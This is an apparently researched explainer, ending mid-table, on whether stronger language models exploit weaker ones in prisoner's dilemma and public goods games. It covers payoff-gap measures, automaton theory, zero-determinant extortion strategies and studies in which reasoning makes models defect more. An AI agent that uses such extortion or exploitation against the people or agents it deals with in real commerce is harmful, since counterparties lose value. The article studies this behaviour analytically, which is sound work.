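# Exploitation and payoff transfer between stronger and weaker language models in social dilemmas

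## What does it mean for one language model to exploit another?

Companies now run large language models, which are programs that continue text, as agents that search for goods, negotiate prices, place orders and answer customers. The other party in a deal is often a model too. One side may use a leading laboratory's newest model while the other uses a small or outdated one that costs much less. Researchers study which side gains more in such pairings, using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe any such interaction by its players, the strategies open to them, the payoffs from each combination of strategies, and the information each player holds.

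In this field, a model exploits its partner when it gains from the partner's cooperation without cooperating in return. The term describes conduct and outcome, regardless of intention. A model that defects on every move because of some accident of its training leaves its partner just as badly off as one that plans to. Judging whether a result counts as exploitation is harder than it looks, because a player can outscore its partner without gaining anything, or gain at its partner's expense and still not outscore it.

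### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

Most of the experiments use social dilemmas. A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, which takes its name from a story about two accomplices whom the police question separately. Each hopes for a lighter sentence by informing on the other, but if both inform, both fare worse than if both had kept silent. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the game the following payoffs, with player A's listed first:

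| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore scores more by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so two players who each act in their own interest get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player gains by switching alone.

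Axelrod's definition also requires mutual cooperation to give each player more than the average of 5 and 0. Otherwise, the players could escape their dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other. The payoffs above meet this condition, since 3 exceeds 2.5. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, call these four payoffs the conventional values, and several experimenters have used them with language models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, uses them too, but adds a "harsh" variant that raises the 5 to 7. In that variant, two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma in Axelrod's strict sense.

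The public goods game extends the problem to a group. In Affonso's version, four players each hold ten tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays each player a fixed fraction of a token, called the marginal per capita return, whether or not that player contributed. At a return of 0.5, a contributed token yields two tokens for the group but only half a token for the player who contributed it. Each player ends with 20 tokens if all four contribute everything and 10 if nobody contributes. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free-rider ends with 25 and the contributors with 15 each. Affonso also ran the game at returns of 0.8 and 0.3. At 0.3, three full contributors with one free-rider end with 9 tokens each, less than the 10 they started with.

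In both games, the argument for defection holds when the players meet only once, because their choices cannot affect later rounds. In theory, it also holds when they play a known number of rounds. Both players should defect in the last round, since nothing follows. Both can foresee this, so cooperating in the round before gains them nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. It fails only if the players do not know which round is the last. Many experiments with language models, including Affonso's, nonetheless announce the number of rounds, so the textbook benchmark is constant defection and any cooperation departs from it.

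In a repeated game, a player can also base its moves on what its partner has done. Conditional cooperation means cooperating as long as the partner does and defecting after it defects. The simplest form is tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the partner's previous move. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat was the simplest of the fourteen entries and scored the most points. It won again in a second tournament with sixty-two entries, where all the entrants knew the result of the first.

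### How a language model plays

The experimenter writes the game out as text. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which have long been superseded, but later experimenters adopted their procedure. Each model receives a prompt that presents the game from its own side, with the rules and payoffs in sentences, a record of the rounds so far, and a question asking which option it chooses. Neither prompt contains the partner's current choice, so the moves are in effect simultaneous. Each model answers with a single token, the smallest unit of text it produces. The experimenter adds both choices and both scores to the record and sends the next prompt, for ten rounds in total. The models' parameters stay fixed throughout, so a model can learn about its partner only from the record.

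Akata and colleagues labelled the options F and J so that no word in the prompt would hint at the decent choice. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) show in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* that this precaution matters a good deal. They told their models to act as rational agents and maximize their own total payoff, named the game, and labelled the options Cooperate and Defect. When asked for a one-word answer, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated with copies of themselves in every round. With a neutral description, the labels Circle and Square, and rescaled payoffs of the same structure, the three models' cooperation fell to between 36 and 52 percent, while Llama-3-8B's rose from 2 to 72 percent. Experiments with and without moral vocabulary therefore measure different behavior, even when the incentives are the same.

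Experiments also differ in how they prompt the model and select its answer. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) divides the prompt into a fixed part with the rules, the number of rounds and the player's objective, a changing part with recent rounds and running totals, and an instruction to choose. It tested how accurately Llama 2 answered comprehension questions with and without explicit score counts before settling on the version with them. Some researchers ask for only an answer, while others let the model reason first. Some always take the model's most probable answer, as Akata and colleagues did, while others sample from its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce cooperation on one run and defection on another.

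### Who counts as stronger

A self-pairing is a game between two instances of the same model, and a cross-pairing is a game between two different models. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call these self-play and cross-play, while *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, calls the self-pairing "mirror-play". The benchmark uses mirror-play to measure how much value two copies create together and cross-play to rank the models as competitors. Hao and colleagues use "self-play" in its older machine learning sense, a training method in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself. A self-pairing involves no training and serves as a control, since two copies of one model cannot differ in capability.

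One model is stronger than another only by some measure of capability, and every measure in use has a defect. Parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside the model, is the easiest to state, but companies that sell access to their models seldom publish it, and it can mislead even when it is public. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 two-player games with random payoffs and neutral labels, had each model play against a copy of itself, and counted the games in which the frequencies of its choices came close to an exact equilibrium. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 42 percent of the games, Qwen2.5-32B in 17 percent, and Llama-3-8B in 8 percent. Llama-3-70B, which is nearly nine times the size of Llama-3-8B, did so in none.

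Product tier is a model's place in its provider's range, from budget to flagship, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares bargaining models by tier. Tiers are public, but each provider defines its own, so one company's middle product may outclass another's best. Release generation is also public. Newer models are usually more capable, but their providers have also changed the training data and the methods for shaping behaviour, so a difference in conduct may come from capability or from either of these changes. A leaderboard rating puts models from all providers on one scale, but it ranks them only on what the leaderboard tests, which may be how much people like their chat answers.

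Another option is to measure each model alone on a task close to the one at issue. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) ranks twelve models by the profit each made as the only agent in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, before looking at how they treat one another. This is probably the most relevant of these measures for commerce. But a ranking leaves out the size of the differences in profit, so the gap between first and second place counts as much as the gap between eleventh and twelfth, even if one is much larger.

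### The payoff gap

The obvious test for exploitation is to compare the two scores. One player's payoff minus the other's in the same game is the payoff gap, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it has a simple structure. Every round falls into one of four classes: both cooperate, both defect, only A defects, or only B defects. Adding up the points gives

A's payoff = 3 × (both cooperate) + 1 × (both defect) + 5 × (only A defects) + 0 × (only B defects)

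B's payoff = 3 × (both cooperate) + 1 × (both defect) + 0 × (only A defects) + 5 × (only B defects)

where each bracket stands for the number of such rounds. Subtract the lower line from the upper. The rounds in which both did the same thing cancel, and what remains is

payoff gap = (5 − 0) × (rounds in which only A defects − rounds in which only B defects).

The cancelled terms are the trouble with this measure. A hundred rounds of mutual defection leave no trace in the gap, and neither do a hundred rounds of mutual cooperation, though the players are 200 points apiece richer after the latter. (The public goods game behaves alike. Everyone draws the same amount from the pot, so the gap between two players in a round is just the difference between what they put in.)

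Against tit-for-tat, the payoff gap depends only on whether the partner defects in the final round, so it carries almost no information about the rest of the game. Tit-for-tat copies each defection one round later, so its partner defects exactly as often as it does, or once more if the partner defects in the final round. The gap is 5 points if the partner defects in that round and zero if it does not.

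The two players' combined payoff shows what the gap between their payoffs leaves out. Lost joint payoff is how far that total falls short of the 6 points a round that mutual cooperation would give. The pair loses 1 point when only one player defects, since they earn 5 together, and 4 points when both defect, since they earn only 2. Most of the lost joint payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma comes from retaliation and counter-retaliation, and comparatively little comes from the one-sided defections people mean by exploitation.

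### Three ten-round games

A payoff transfer is an outcome in which one player earns more and the other less than in a stated baseline. We can compare three games against a baseline of mutual cooperation, in which each player would have earned 30 points over ten rounds.

| Game | Defector | Partner | Payoff gap | Change from 30 each | Lost joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant defection against tit-for-tat | 14 | 9 | 5 | −16 and −21 | 37 |
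| Defection in the last round only, against constant cooperation | 32 | 27 | 5 | +2 and −3 | 1 |
| Constant defection against constant cooperation | 50 | 0 | 50 | +20 and −30 | 10 |

In a ten-round game against tit-for-tat, a constant defector wins the first round 5 points to 0. Both players then defect for nine rounds at 1 point each, so the totals are 14 and 9. A player that defects only in the last round earns 3 points in each of the first nine rounds and 5 in the last, finishing with 32 to its partner's 27. The payoff gap is 5 in both games, but the constant defector earned less than half of what it could have, and its partner also did badly. The last-round defector gained 2 points over full cooperation while its partner lost 3, so the word "transfer" fits. Constant defection against a partner that never retaliates is a larger transfer of the same kind.

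In this game, a one-sided defection puts the defector 2 points above the baseline of 3 and the partner 3 points below it, so the partner loses more than the defector gains. Mutual defection puts each player 2 points below the baseline. A player whose partner never defects alone therefore finishes above the baseline only if it defects alone in more rounds than both players defect together. Exploitation benefits a player whose partner keeps cooperating, but it leaves both players worse off if the partner retaliates promptly.

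Axelrod's tournament contains a pair of games much like the ones in the table. Each game ran to 200 rounds, so mutual cooperation was worth 600 points to each player. In the scores that Rapoport and colleagues reprint, an entry listed as T&C beat tit-for-tat by 600 to 595, and one listed as JO beat it by 230 to 225. The T&C score fits 198 rounds of cooperation, one successful defection by T&C and a final round of retaliation. Even T&C's win was not a transfer on the strict definition, because the retaliation took away the 2 points its defection had gained, leaving it with the 600 it would have had from mutual cooperation.

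Tit-for-tat came first in the tournament on points, with an average of 504, but last on games won, with none. The entry with the most wins, twelve, came eleventh on points. Rapoport and colleagues found practically no correlation between the two rankings (−0.10) and saw this as a reason to doubt tit-for-tat's reputation, since most sports count wins. Later work has also narrowed the claims made for tit-for-tat. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that does well everywhere. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, in its summary of that work, describes the winners as nice and reciprocal but also "slightly envious". Whether to count points or wins depends on the purpose. Someone who uses an agent to trade wants to know how much it earned, and the number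 of partners it outscored is a poor guide to that.

### More or less than what?

Axelrod saw people judge their results by the wrong standard. He had pairs of students play several dozen rounds as if each point were a dollar, and told them not to care whether they scored more or less than their partner. They cared anyway, because the partner's score was the only comparison available. Sooner or later one student defected to get ahead, the other retaliated, and both ended up with fewer points. Axelrod proposed asking whether another player in the same position could have done better against the same partner. The constant defector in the table did badly by that standard. It scored 14 points in ten rounds against tit-for-tat, when it could have scored the maximum of 32 by cooperating until the last round and then defecting.

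The test is useful to a player who wants advice. Judging whether a model gained at its partner's expense requires knowing what both would have earned otherwise, and there are at least three possible baselines: mutual cooperation, the stronger model paired with itself, and the weaker model paired with itself. Using different baselines can give different verdicts on the same game. Suppose the stronger model, by whatever measure of strength, cooperates for seven rounds and then defects to the end, while the weaker model plays tit-for-tat. The stronger model earns 28 and the weaker 23. Two copies of the stronger model would both defect from round eight and earn 24 each, so by that baseline the stronger model gained at the weaker one's expense. But if two copies of the weaker model occasionally defect by mistake, retaliate against each other, and average 20 each, then both models gained by that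 baseline.

| Baseline | Stronger model (28) | Weaker model (23) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation, 30 each | −2 | −7 | Both lose |
| Stronger model's self-pairing, 24 each | +4 | −1 | Payoff transfer to the stronger |
| Weaker model's self-pairing, 20 each | +8 | +3 | Both gain |

No arithmetic can choose among these. The most natural comparison for unequal partners is probably to hold each model to its own record, and ask what it gained or lost by meeting the other in place of a copy of itself. Write P(X, Y) for model X's average payoff in games against model Y, S for the stronger model and W for the weaker. Then

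stronger model's gain = P(S, W) − P(S, S)

weaker model's gain = P(W, S) − P(W, W).

If the upper line is positive and the lower line is negative, there is a transfer to the stronger model. If the signs are reversed, the transfer is to the weaker model. If both are negative, mixing the models left both worse off. In the example, the gains are 4 and 3, so both models did better than they would have among their own kind, even though the stronger model defected first and finished ahead.

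Self-pairing records differ enough for this to matter. In the named game that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ran, two copies of Llama-3-70B cooperate throughout, which over ten rounds would earn them 30 points each, while two copies of Llama-3-8B defect nearly always and would each end near 10. If the two models played each other and both earned 20, the smaller would have gained at the larger's expense without finishing ahead. The payoff gap would be zero, but compared with their self-pairing scores, the smaller model would have gained about 10 points and the larger would have lost 10.

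The example also shows a weakness of the self-pairing baseline. A habitual defector scores so poorly with its own copy that almost any other partner raises its payoff, and the baseline counts this as a gain even though the model's own defection caused the low score. It is safer to also report the loss relative to mutual cooperation. Bargaining games have no agreed cooperative payoff to measure from, so researchers have built an exploitation index for them using fair-division baselines, meaning the split that a neutral rule would give.

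### Differences that only look like capability

A model's position in a game can produce a payoff gap on its own. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had identical copies play matching pennies, in which player A wins a point from player B when their choices match and loses one when they differ. With each model always giving its most probable answer, player A won all fifty rounds in the self-pairings of Llama-3-70B and of Qwen2.5-72B, a payoff gap of 100 points. Matching pennies has no cooperation to exploit, but position also affected payoffs in *When Agents Lie* (2026), where groups of five agents announce their moves in turn. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 on average when it spoke first and 0.23 when it spoke last. The GPT agents outscored it in both cases, so position explains only part of the gap. Researchers can correct for position by playing every pairing both ways round,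 as Akata and colleagues did.

A more common fault is running too few trials. When Qwen2.5-32B reasoned step by step before playing its own copy, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured an average distance from equilibrium of 0.44, on a scale from 0 for mutual defection to 2 for unbroken cooperation, with a standard deviation of 0.75 over ten runs. An experimenter could learn almost nothing from a single run of that pairing. Fifty rounds within one run don't make up for this, because each round depends on those before it. Results from one game also don't reliably carry over to others. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), which tried to replicate a negotiation benchmark, found that a model's performance varied inconsistently from one game to the next.

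Differences between providers are the hardest to separate from capability, because comparing a strong model with a weak one so often means comparing two companies. Among Affonso's 25 models, the provider explained more of the variation in cooperation than size, reasoning capability or generation did. The apparent effect of capability therefore depends on which models are compared. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time, and comparing it with Claude Opus 4.6, a flagship that cooperated 71.5 percent of the time, suggests that capability makes models more cooperative, while comparing it with GPT-4o Mini, an older small model from the same company that cooperated 50.3 percent of the time, suggests the opposite. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 is also flawed because the two models faced different opponents. Affonso tested Claude Opus 4.6 only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat,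 with one trial for each combination of game and opponent, whereas GPT-5 Nano also played fifteen other models and its own copy, with five trials each. A conditional cooperator's cooperation rate depends heavily on its opponents.

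## Does game theory predict that the stronger player takes more?

Whether the stronger player takes more depends on the game. Because game theorists define their players, they can change a player's capability and hold everything else fixed, which experimenters comparing language models cannot do. They give two players the same game and the same aim, but let one use more complicated strategies. Where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, a player with enough computing power wins, but it needs an enormous lead over its opponent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the stronger player can finish ahead or behind, and the advantage often goes to whichever player sticks to its strategy regardless of what the other does.

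### Players as small machines

The usual model of a limited player is a finite automaton, which Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, calls "the simplest theoretical model of a computer". It has a fixed number of internal states, including a starting state. Each state specifies a move, and a rule determines the next state from the current one and the partner's last move. The number of states is the automaton's size, which represents the player's power. A constant defector needs one state and tit-for-tat needs two. An automaton that cooperates with a cooperating partner for 99 rounds and defects in the hundredth needs 100 states, because it can count rounds only by changing state.

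That last fact undermines the textbook argument for constant defection in a game of known length, which starts from the last round and works backwards. Suppose two players meet for 100 rounds, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 used above, and each has at least two states but fewer than 100. Let both play grim trigger, a two-state strategy that cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects forever. A player who first defects in round 99 gets 5 and then 1, the same total as cooperating in both rounds for 3 each. Defecting earlier gives a lower total. Only a first defection in round 100 would give a higher one, and neither player has enough states to count to round 100. Neither can therefore gain by switching strategies, and both cooperate to the end.

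Neyman proved a much more general result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both automata have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, the game has an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from mutual cooperation. Automata at the upper end have far more states than they need to count to the last round, so the simple argument about grim trigger doesn't apply to them, and the players in Neyman's equilibrium choose their automata at random.

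A later theorem in Neyman's survey is more relevant to unequal players. It lets the larger automaton be any size and requires only that the smaller one's size grow more slowly than an exponential function of the number of rounds. Cooperation is therefore still possible when one player can count to the last round, as long as its partner is limited. Constant defection becomes the only outcome again once both automata are exponentially large.

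The same theorem allows nearly any feasible pair of average payoffs as an equilibrium of a long game, provided each player gets at least the 1 point it would get from mutual defection. Size alone does not determine which pair the players reach. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the possible pairs range from 13/3 for the larger player and 1 for the smaller, through 3 each, to 1 for the larger and 13/3 for the smaller.

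### How much larger is large enough?

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, players gain nothing by cooperating and compete only to predict each other. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, asked how much larger an automaton must be to profit from its opponent's limits in such a game. (The paper first circulated in 1986 and appeared in a journal in 1993.) Matching pennies illustrates the problem well.

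A player with n states can defend itself well by tossing a coin n times before the game and then repeating the resulting sequence of heads and tails. An opponent that knew the sequence could win every round, but there are 2^n possible sequences, and an automaton needs states both to identify the sequence and to respond to it. Ben-Porath proved that if the larger automaton's size is any polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰, its advantage approaches zero as n grows. For n = 20, n² is 400, while there are 1,048,576 possible sequences. An exponentially larger automaton does win. In the limit, it holds the smaller one to the worst result that a player choosing a single fixed move could suffer, which in matching pennies means losing every round.

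These theorems probably overstate how well weak players do. Ben-Porath separates the complexity of carrying out a strategy from the complexity of finding it, and limits only the first. His weaker player cannot run a large automaton, but it picks the best of the small ones and randomizes perfectly. A weak language model may choose poorly among the strategies it can carry out, and may also randomize poorly.

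### How a weak player can profit from its own rigidity

*Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) matches a finite automaton against a player with no limits. In a zero-sum game, the unbounded player holds the automaton to the payoff it can guarantee itself. In other games, the unbounded player still has a dominant strategy, one that is best against every automaton it might face. Roughly, it tries out moves until it knows which automaton it is facing, then gives the best reply forever. But this makes it easy to predict, so the weaker player can choose an automaton whose best reply benefits the weaker player, which Gilboa and Samet call "blackmail".

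A four-state automaton is enough to show how the blackmail works. It starts in state 1.

| State | Automaton's move | Next state if the partner cooperates | Next state if the partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Cooperate | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Defect | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Defect | 1 | 4 |

A partner that always cooperates keeps the automaton alternating between states 1 and 2. The partner earns 0 and 3, an average of 1.5, while the automaton earns 5 and 3, an average of 4. The partner could earn 5 by defecting when the automaton cooperates in state 2, but it would then have to cooperate through states 3, 4 and 1, earning 0 in each, before the automaton cooperated again. That would average 1.25 over the four rounds. Constant defection would earn it 1 per round. A partner with unlimited computing power would therefore work out that unconditional cooperation is its best reply,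 and cooperate. A less capable partner that always defected would earn half a point less per round than if it always cooperated, and the automaton would earn three points less.

In this arrangement the automaton gains from being unable to change. If the unbounded player could commit to the same four states, and the weaker one could adapt, the payoffs would be reversed. Being more intelligent doesn't make a player able to commit, and if its partner knows it can always reconsider, the partner has a reason to hold out.

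The theorem has a condition that limits its use outside mathematics. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, explain that Gilboa and Samet had to exclude "vengeful" strategies, such as grim trigger, which punish an early move forever. Against grim trigger, a player that defects once to see what happens permanently loses its opponent's cooperation before learning anything. Gilboa and Samet therefore require that every state of the automaton be accessible from every other, as in the table. Fortnow and Whang instead allow a grace period for learning and judge the stronger player only on what it does afterwards.

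Learning is also slow. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton that defects until its partner plays a secret sequence of moves, such as cooperate, defect, cooperate, cooperate, defect, and then cooperates for as long as the partner defects. An automaton with n states can have a secret sequence n − 1 moves long. However the partner searches, some sequence takes more than 2^(n−1) moves to find, and the partner earns at most 1 point a round during those moves. With eleven states, that is 1,024 rounds. In theory, the stronger player's advantage depends on the game being long enough for it to study its partner, and the ten rounds that Akata and colleagues gave their language models would be too few.

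### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a whole family of rigid strategies that let one player fix the relation between the two scores. The discovery surprised people in the field, since theorists had studied the game for decades. Each strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The extortionate ones guarantee that, in the long run,

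A's average − 1 = χ × (B's average − 1)

where A is the extortioner, 1 is the payoff from mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. Whatever B gains over mutual defection, A gains χ times as much. Press and Dyson give the following probabilities for a factor of 3.

| Previous round | A cooperates next with probability | A switches its move with probability | (A's payoff − 1) − 3 × (B's payoff − 1) |
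|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | 4/26 | −4 |
| Only B defected | 1/2 | 13/26 | −13 |
| Only A defected | 7/26 | 7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson prove the relation with matrix algebra, by making a certain determinant equal zero, and so these are called zero-determinant strategies. The table allows a shorter proof. Over a long game, A must switch from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, give or take one. It leaves cooperation only after the outcomes in the first two rows and returns to it only after the outcome in the third. Multiplying the switching probabilities by 26 gives

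4 × (both cooperate) + 13 × (only B defects) = 7 × (only A defects)

where each bracket is now a share of all rounds. Those are the same numbers as in the last column. The average of that column over the whole game is therefore zero, and A's gain over mutual defection is three times B's. Nothing in the argument depends on how B plays.

If B always cooperates, only the first and third outcomes occur, in the ratio 7 to 4. A averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and B averages 21/11, or about 1.91. Compared with mutual cooperation, A gains 8/11 of a point per round and B loses 12/11, so this is a payoff transfer even though A cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds. B cannot average more than 21/11, and any increase in its score comes with an increase three times as large in A's.

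A partner that improves its own score step by step will therefore end up being exploited. Press and Dyson simulated such a partner against an extortioner with a fixed strategy and a factor of 5. In all ten runs they show, the learner ended up cooperating fully and scored about 1.59 points a round, while the extortioner scored about 3.94. A very high factor gives B little reason to cooperate, because B then earns hardly more than the 1 point it gets from mutual defection.

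The extortioner only has to remember one round and draw random numbers, so it doesn't need to be a powerful player. Press and Dyson also prove that a longer memory gives B no advantage against it, because any long-memory strategy earns exactly what some one-round strategy would earn. B can therefore earn at most 21/11, however much it remembers.

### Refusing to pay

B can still refuse by always defecting. A then soon defects too and never cooperates again, so both players' average payoffs fall to 1. Compared with what they would get if B gave in, B loses 10/11 of a point per round and A loses 30/11. A loses three times as much because the extortion factor would have given A three times B's gain over mutual defection.

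Tit-for-tat does not outscore the extortioner, but it automatically prevents the extortioner from gaining anything by extortion. It never falls more than one defection behind its partner, so the two players' long-run average scores must be equal, and the only equal scores that satisfy the extortioner's equation are 1 and 1.

This can change A's conduct only if A is paying attention. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusal works as a bargaining move if A watches its own score and lowers the factor when that score drops. If A has set the strategy running and "gone to lunch", as they put it, B only hurts itself by refusing. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) develops the first case, with "unbending" partners that benefit from being rigid because they can push an extortioner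 that learns towards fair and reciprocal play.

People appear to give in when they believe resistance is pointless. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) reports laboratory experiments in which people played against extortionate or generous computer programs. When the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were facing a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

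### What happens when extortioners meet each other

An extortioner does well against a partner that yields, but when two extortioners meet, each demands more than the other, and the only scores that satisfy both demands are those of mutual defection. This matters far more in a population where players copy successful strategies than in a single match, because extortioners meet each other more often as they spread.

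Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated a thousand populations of 100 players, each starting with an extortionate strategy. Cooperating cost a player 1 point and gave its partner 3, so mutual cooperation paid 2 each and mutual defection nothing. When the populations could move only among zero-determinant strategies, they drifted from extortion to generosity. A generous strategy also fixes a relation between the scores, but measures it from mutual cooperation:

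partner's shortfall from 2 = χ × generous player's shortfall from 2

with χ between 0 and 1. If anything goes wrong, the generous player loses more than its partner. It never comes out ahead in a match, and it always gets full cooperation from its own copies.

To survive in a population, a generous strategy must still penalize defectors. Stewart and Plotkin show that, in a population of N players under weak selection, a generous zero-determinant strategy resists replacement by every other strategy only if χ is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1). For 100 players, that is 101/199, or about 0.51. A partner that lowers a generous player's score must therefore lose at least half as much itself. In simulations that allowed every strategy with a one-round memory, populations spent more than a hundred times as long near these robust generous strategies as expected by chance.

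The exception is very small populations. With only two players, a strategy spreads by outscoring its only rival, so extortion thrives. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) also concludes that extortion cannot be the final outcome of evolution, though it can help cooperation get started among defectors. But it describes one case where extortion could last, between a host species and the smaller organisms that live inside it. Hosts in that game play only against their guests, so they avoid the low payoffs extortioners get when they meet each other. Strong and weak agents with fixed roles, such as a large seller's agent and its customers' cheaper ones, would be more like these hosts and guests than like Stewart and Plotkin's single population.

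### People of unequal ability

Real players make mistakes, learn from experience and don't choose the best automaton of their size. The closest human test of how unequal ability affects a repeated dilemma comes from Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), they sorted players into groups by intelligence and found that only the higher-scoring groups converged to full cooperation. They then studied mixed groups.

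Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, recruited 214 people in Heidelberg. The subjects took a Raven test, a set of 36 visual puzzles that measures reasoning, and two days later played the prisoner's dilemma for money. In the separated treatment, 108 subjects played only with others from the same half of the scores. In the integrated treatment, the other 106 played in mixed groups. Nobody told the subjects how the groups were formed, and only one guessed that intelligence was involved.

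Mutual cooperation paid 48 units a round and mutual defection 25, while a lone defector got 50 and its partner 12. After every round, the match continued with probability 0.75, so the average match lasted about four rounds and subjects could not know which round would be the last. After each match, subjects were randomly paired with new partners, for up to 42 matches.

The test scores did not predict who cooperated at the start, but the differences grew with experience. Over the first 20 matches, the high-scoring sessions cooperated about 10 percent more often than the mixed ones and earned about 2.5 units more, while the low-scoring sessions cooperated about 22 percent less often and earned about 5.6 units less. After that, the high-scoring and mixed sessions no longer differed significantly, but the low-scoring sessions stayed behind.

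Mixing thus helped the weaker players and cost the stronger ones something. Lower-scoring subjects cooperated much more and earned more in mixed groups than among themselves, and higher-scoring subjects cooperated slightly less and earned less. Average earnings across everyone rose. Measured against each group's record with its own kind, this is a payoff transfer to the weaker side, with a gain in total payoff on top. (Subjects in mixed groups also met partners of their own level, so the figures blend the two kinds of pairing.)

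The abler players did become harsher in mixed groups, where they were less likely to cooperate after a partner's one-sided defection than they were among their peers. Proto and colleagues attribute this to errors. They model each player's strategy as an automaton, much as Neyman does, but in their version a player can enter the wrong state by forgetting what happened or misapplying its own plan. Weaker players make these errors more often. In the model, harsher strategies spread as errors become more common, and the estimates from the experiment fit that pattern. A strong player who readily punishes a weak partner may therefore be reacting to the partner's mistakes rather than trying to exploit the partner.

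The payoffs in this experiment also gave the more able players very little reason to exploit anyone. A player who defected against a cooperating partner gained 2 units in that round but, if the partner retaliated permanently, lost 23 units in each later round, with an average of three rounds to come. In the conventional game, the immediate gain and the later loss per round are both 2 points. The result is good evidence that weaker players can learn cooperation from stronger ones when cooperation is easy to sustain, but weaker evidence about games where defection is tempting.

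It also depends on the players not knowing whom they faced. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told subjects about each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because the more intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew those partners had lower ability.

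## Does greater capability make a language model less cooperative?

In experiments by Proto and colleagues, people who reasoned better learned to cooperate more. The evidence on language models is mixed. Some researchers have found that models cooperate less when they reason more, and others have found that capability barely predicts how much a model cooperates. Most of this disagreement comes from differences in the games, prompt wording and models used. Recent models nearly always defect when they play a game once and are prompted to maximize their own points. In repeated games, their cooperation rates vary widely, and a provider's expensive models often cooperate more than its cheap ones.

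### Reasoning in a one-shot game

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) measured how often GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in May 2024, still cooperated when it was made to think longer. The test was a single-round public goods game with four players. Each player has 100 points and either contributes them all or keeps them. The marginal per capita return is 0.5, so each contribution gives every player, including the contributor, 50 points.

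GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered immediately. When Li and Shirado had it write out five or six reasoning steps before choosing, its cooperation rate fell by about 60 percent. With fifteen steps, it contributed in 33 percent of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had nearly the same effect. In one five-step trial, the model clarified its objective, worked out the consequences of contributing and of not contributing, compared the two, and then considered the uncertainty and secured its own interest. This is more or less the textbook argument for defection, although the prompt hadn't told the model to pursue its own interest.

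Li and Shirado also compared models from four providers with and without built-in reasoning, running 100 trials of each game. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model cooperated.

| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
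| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

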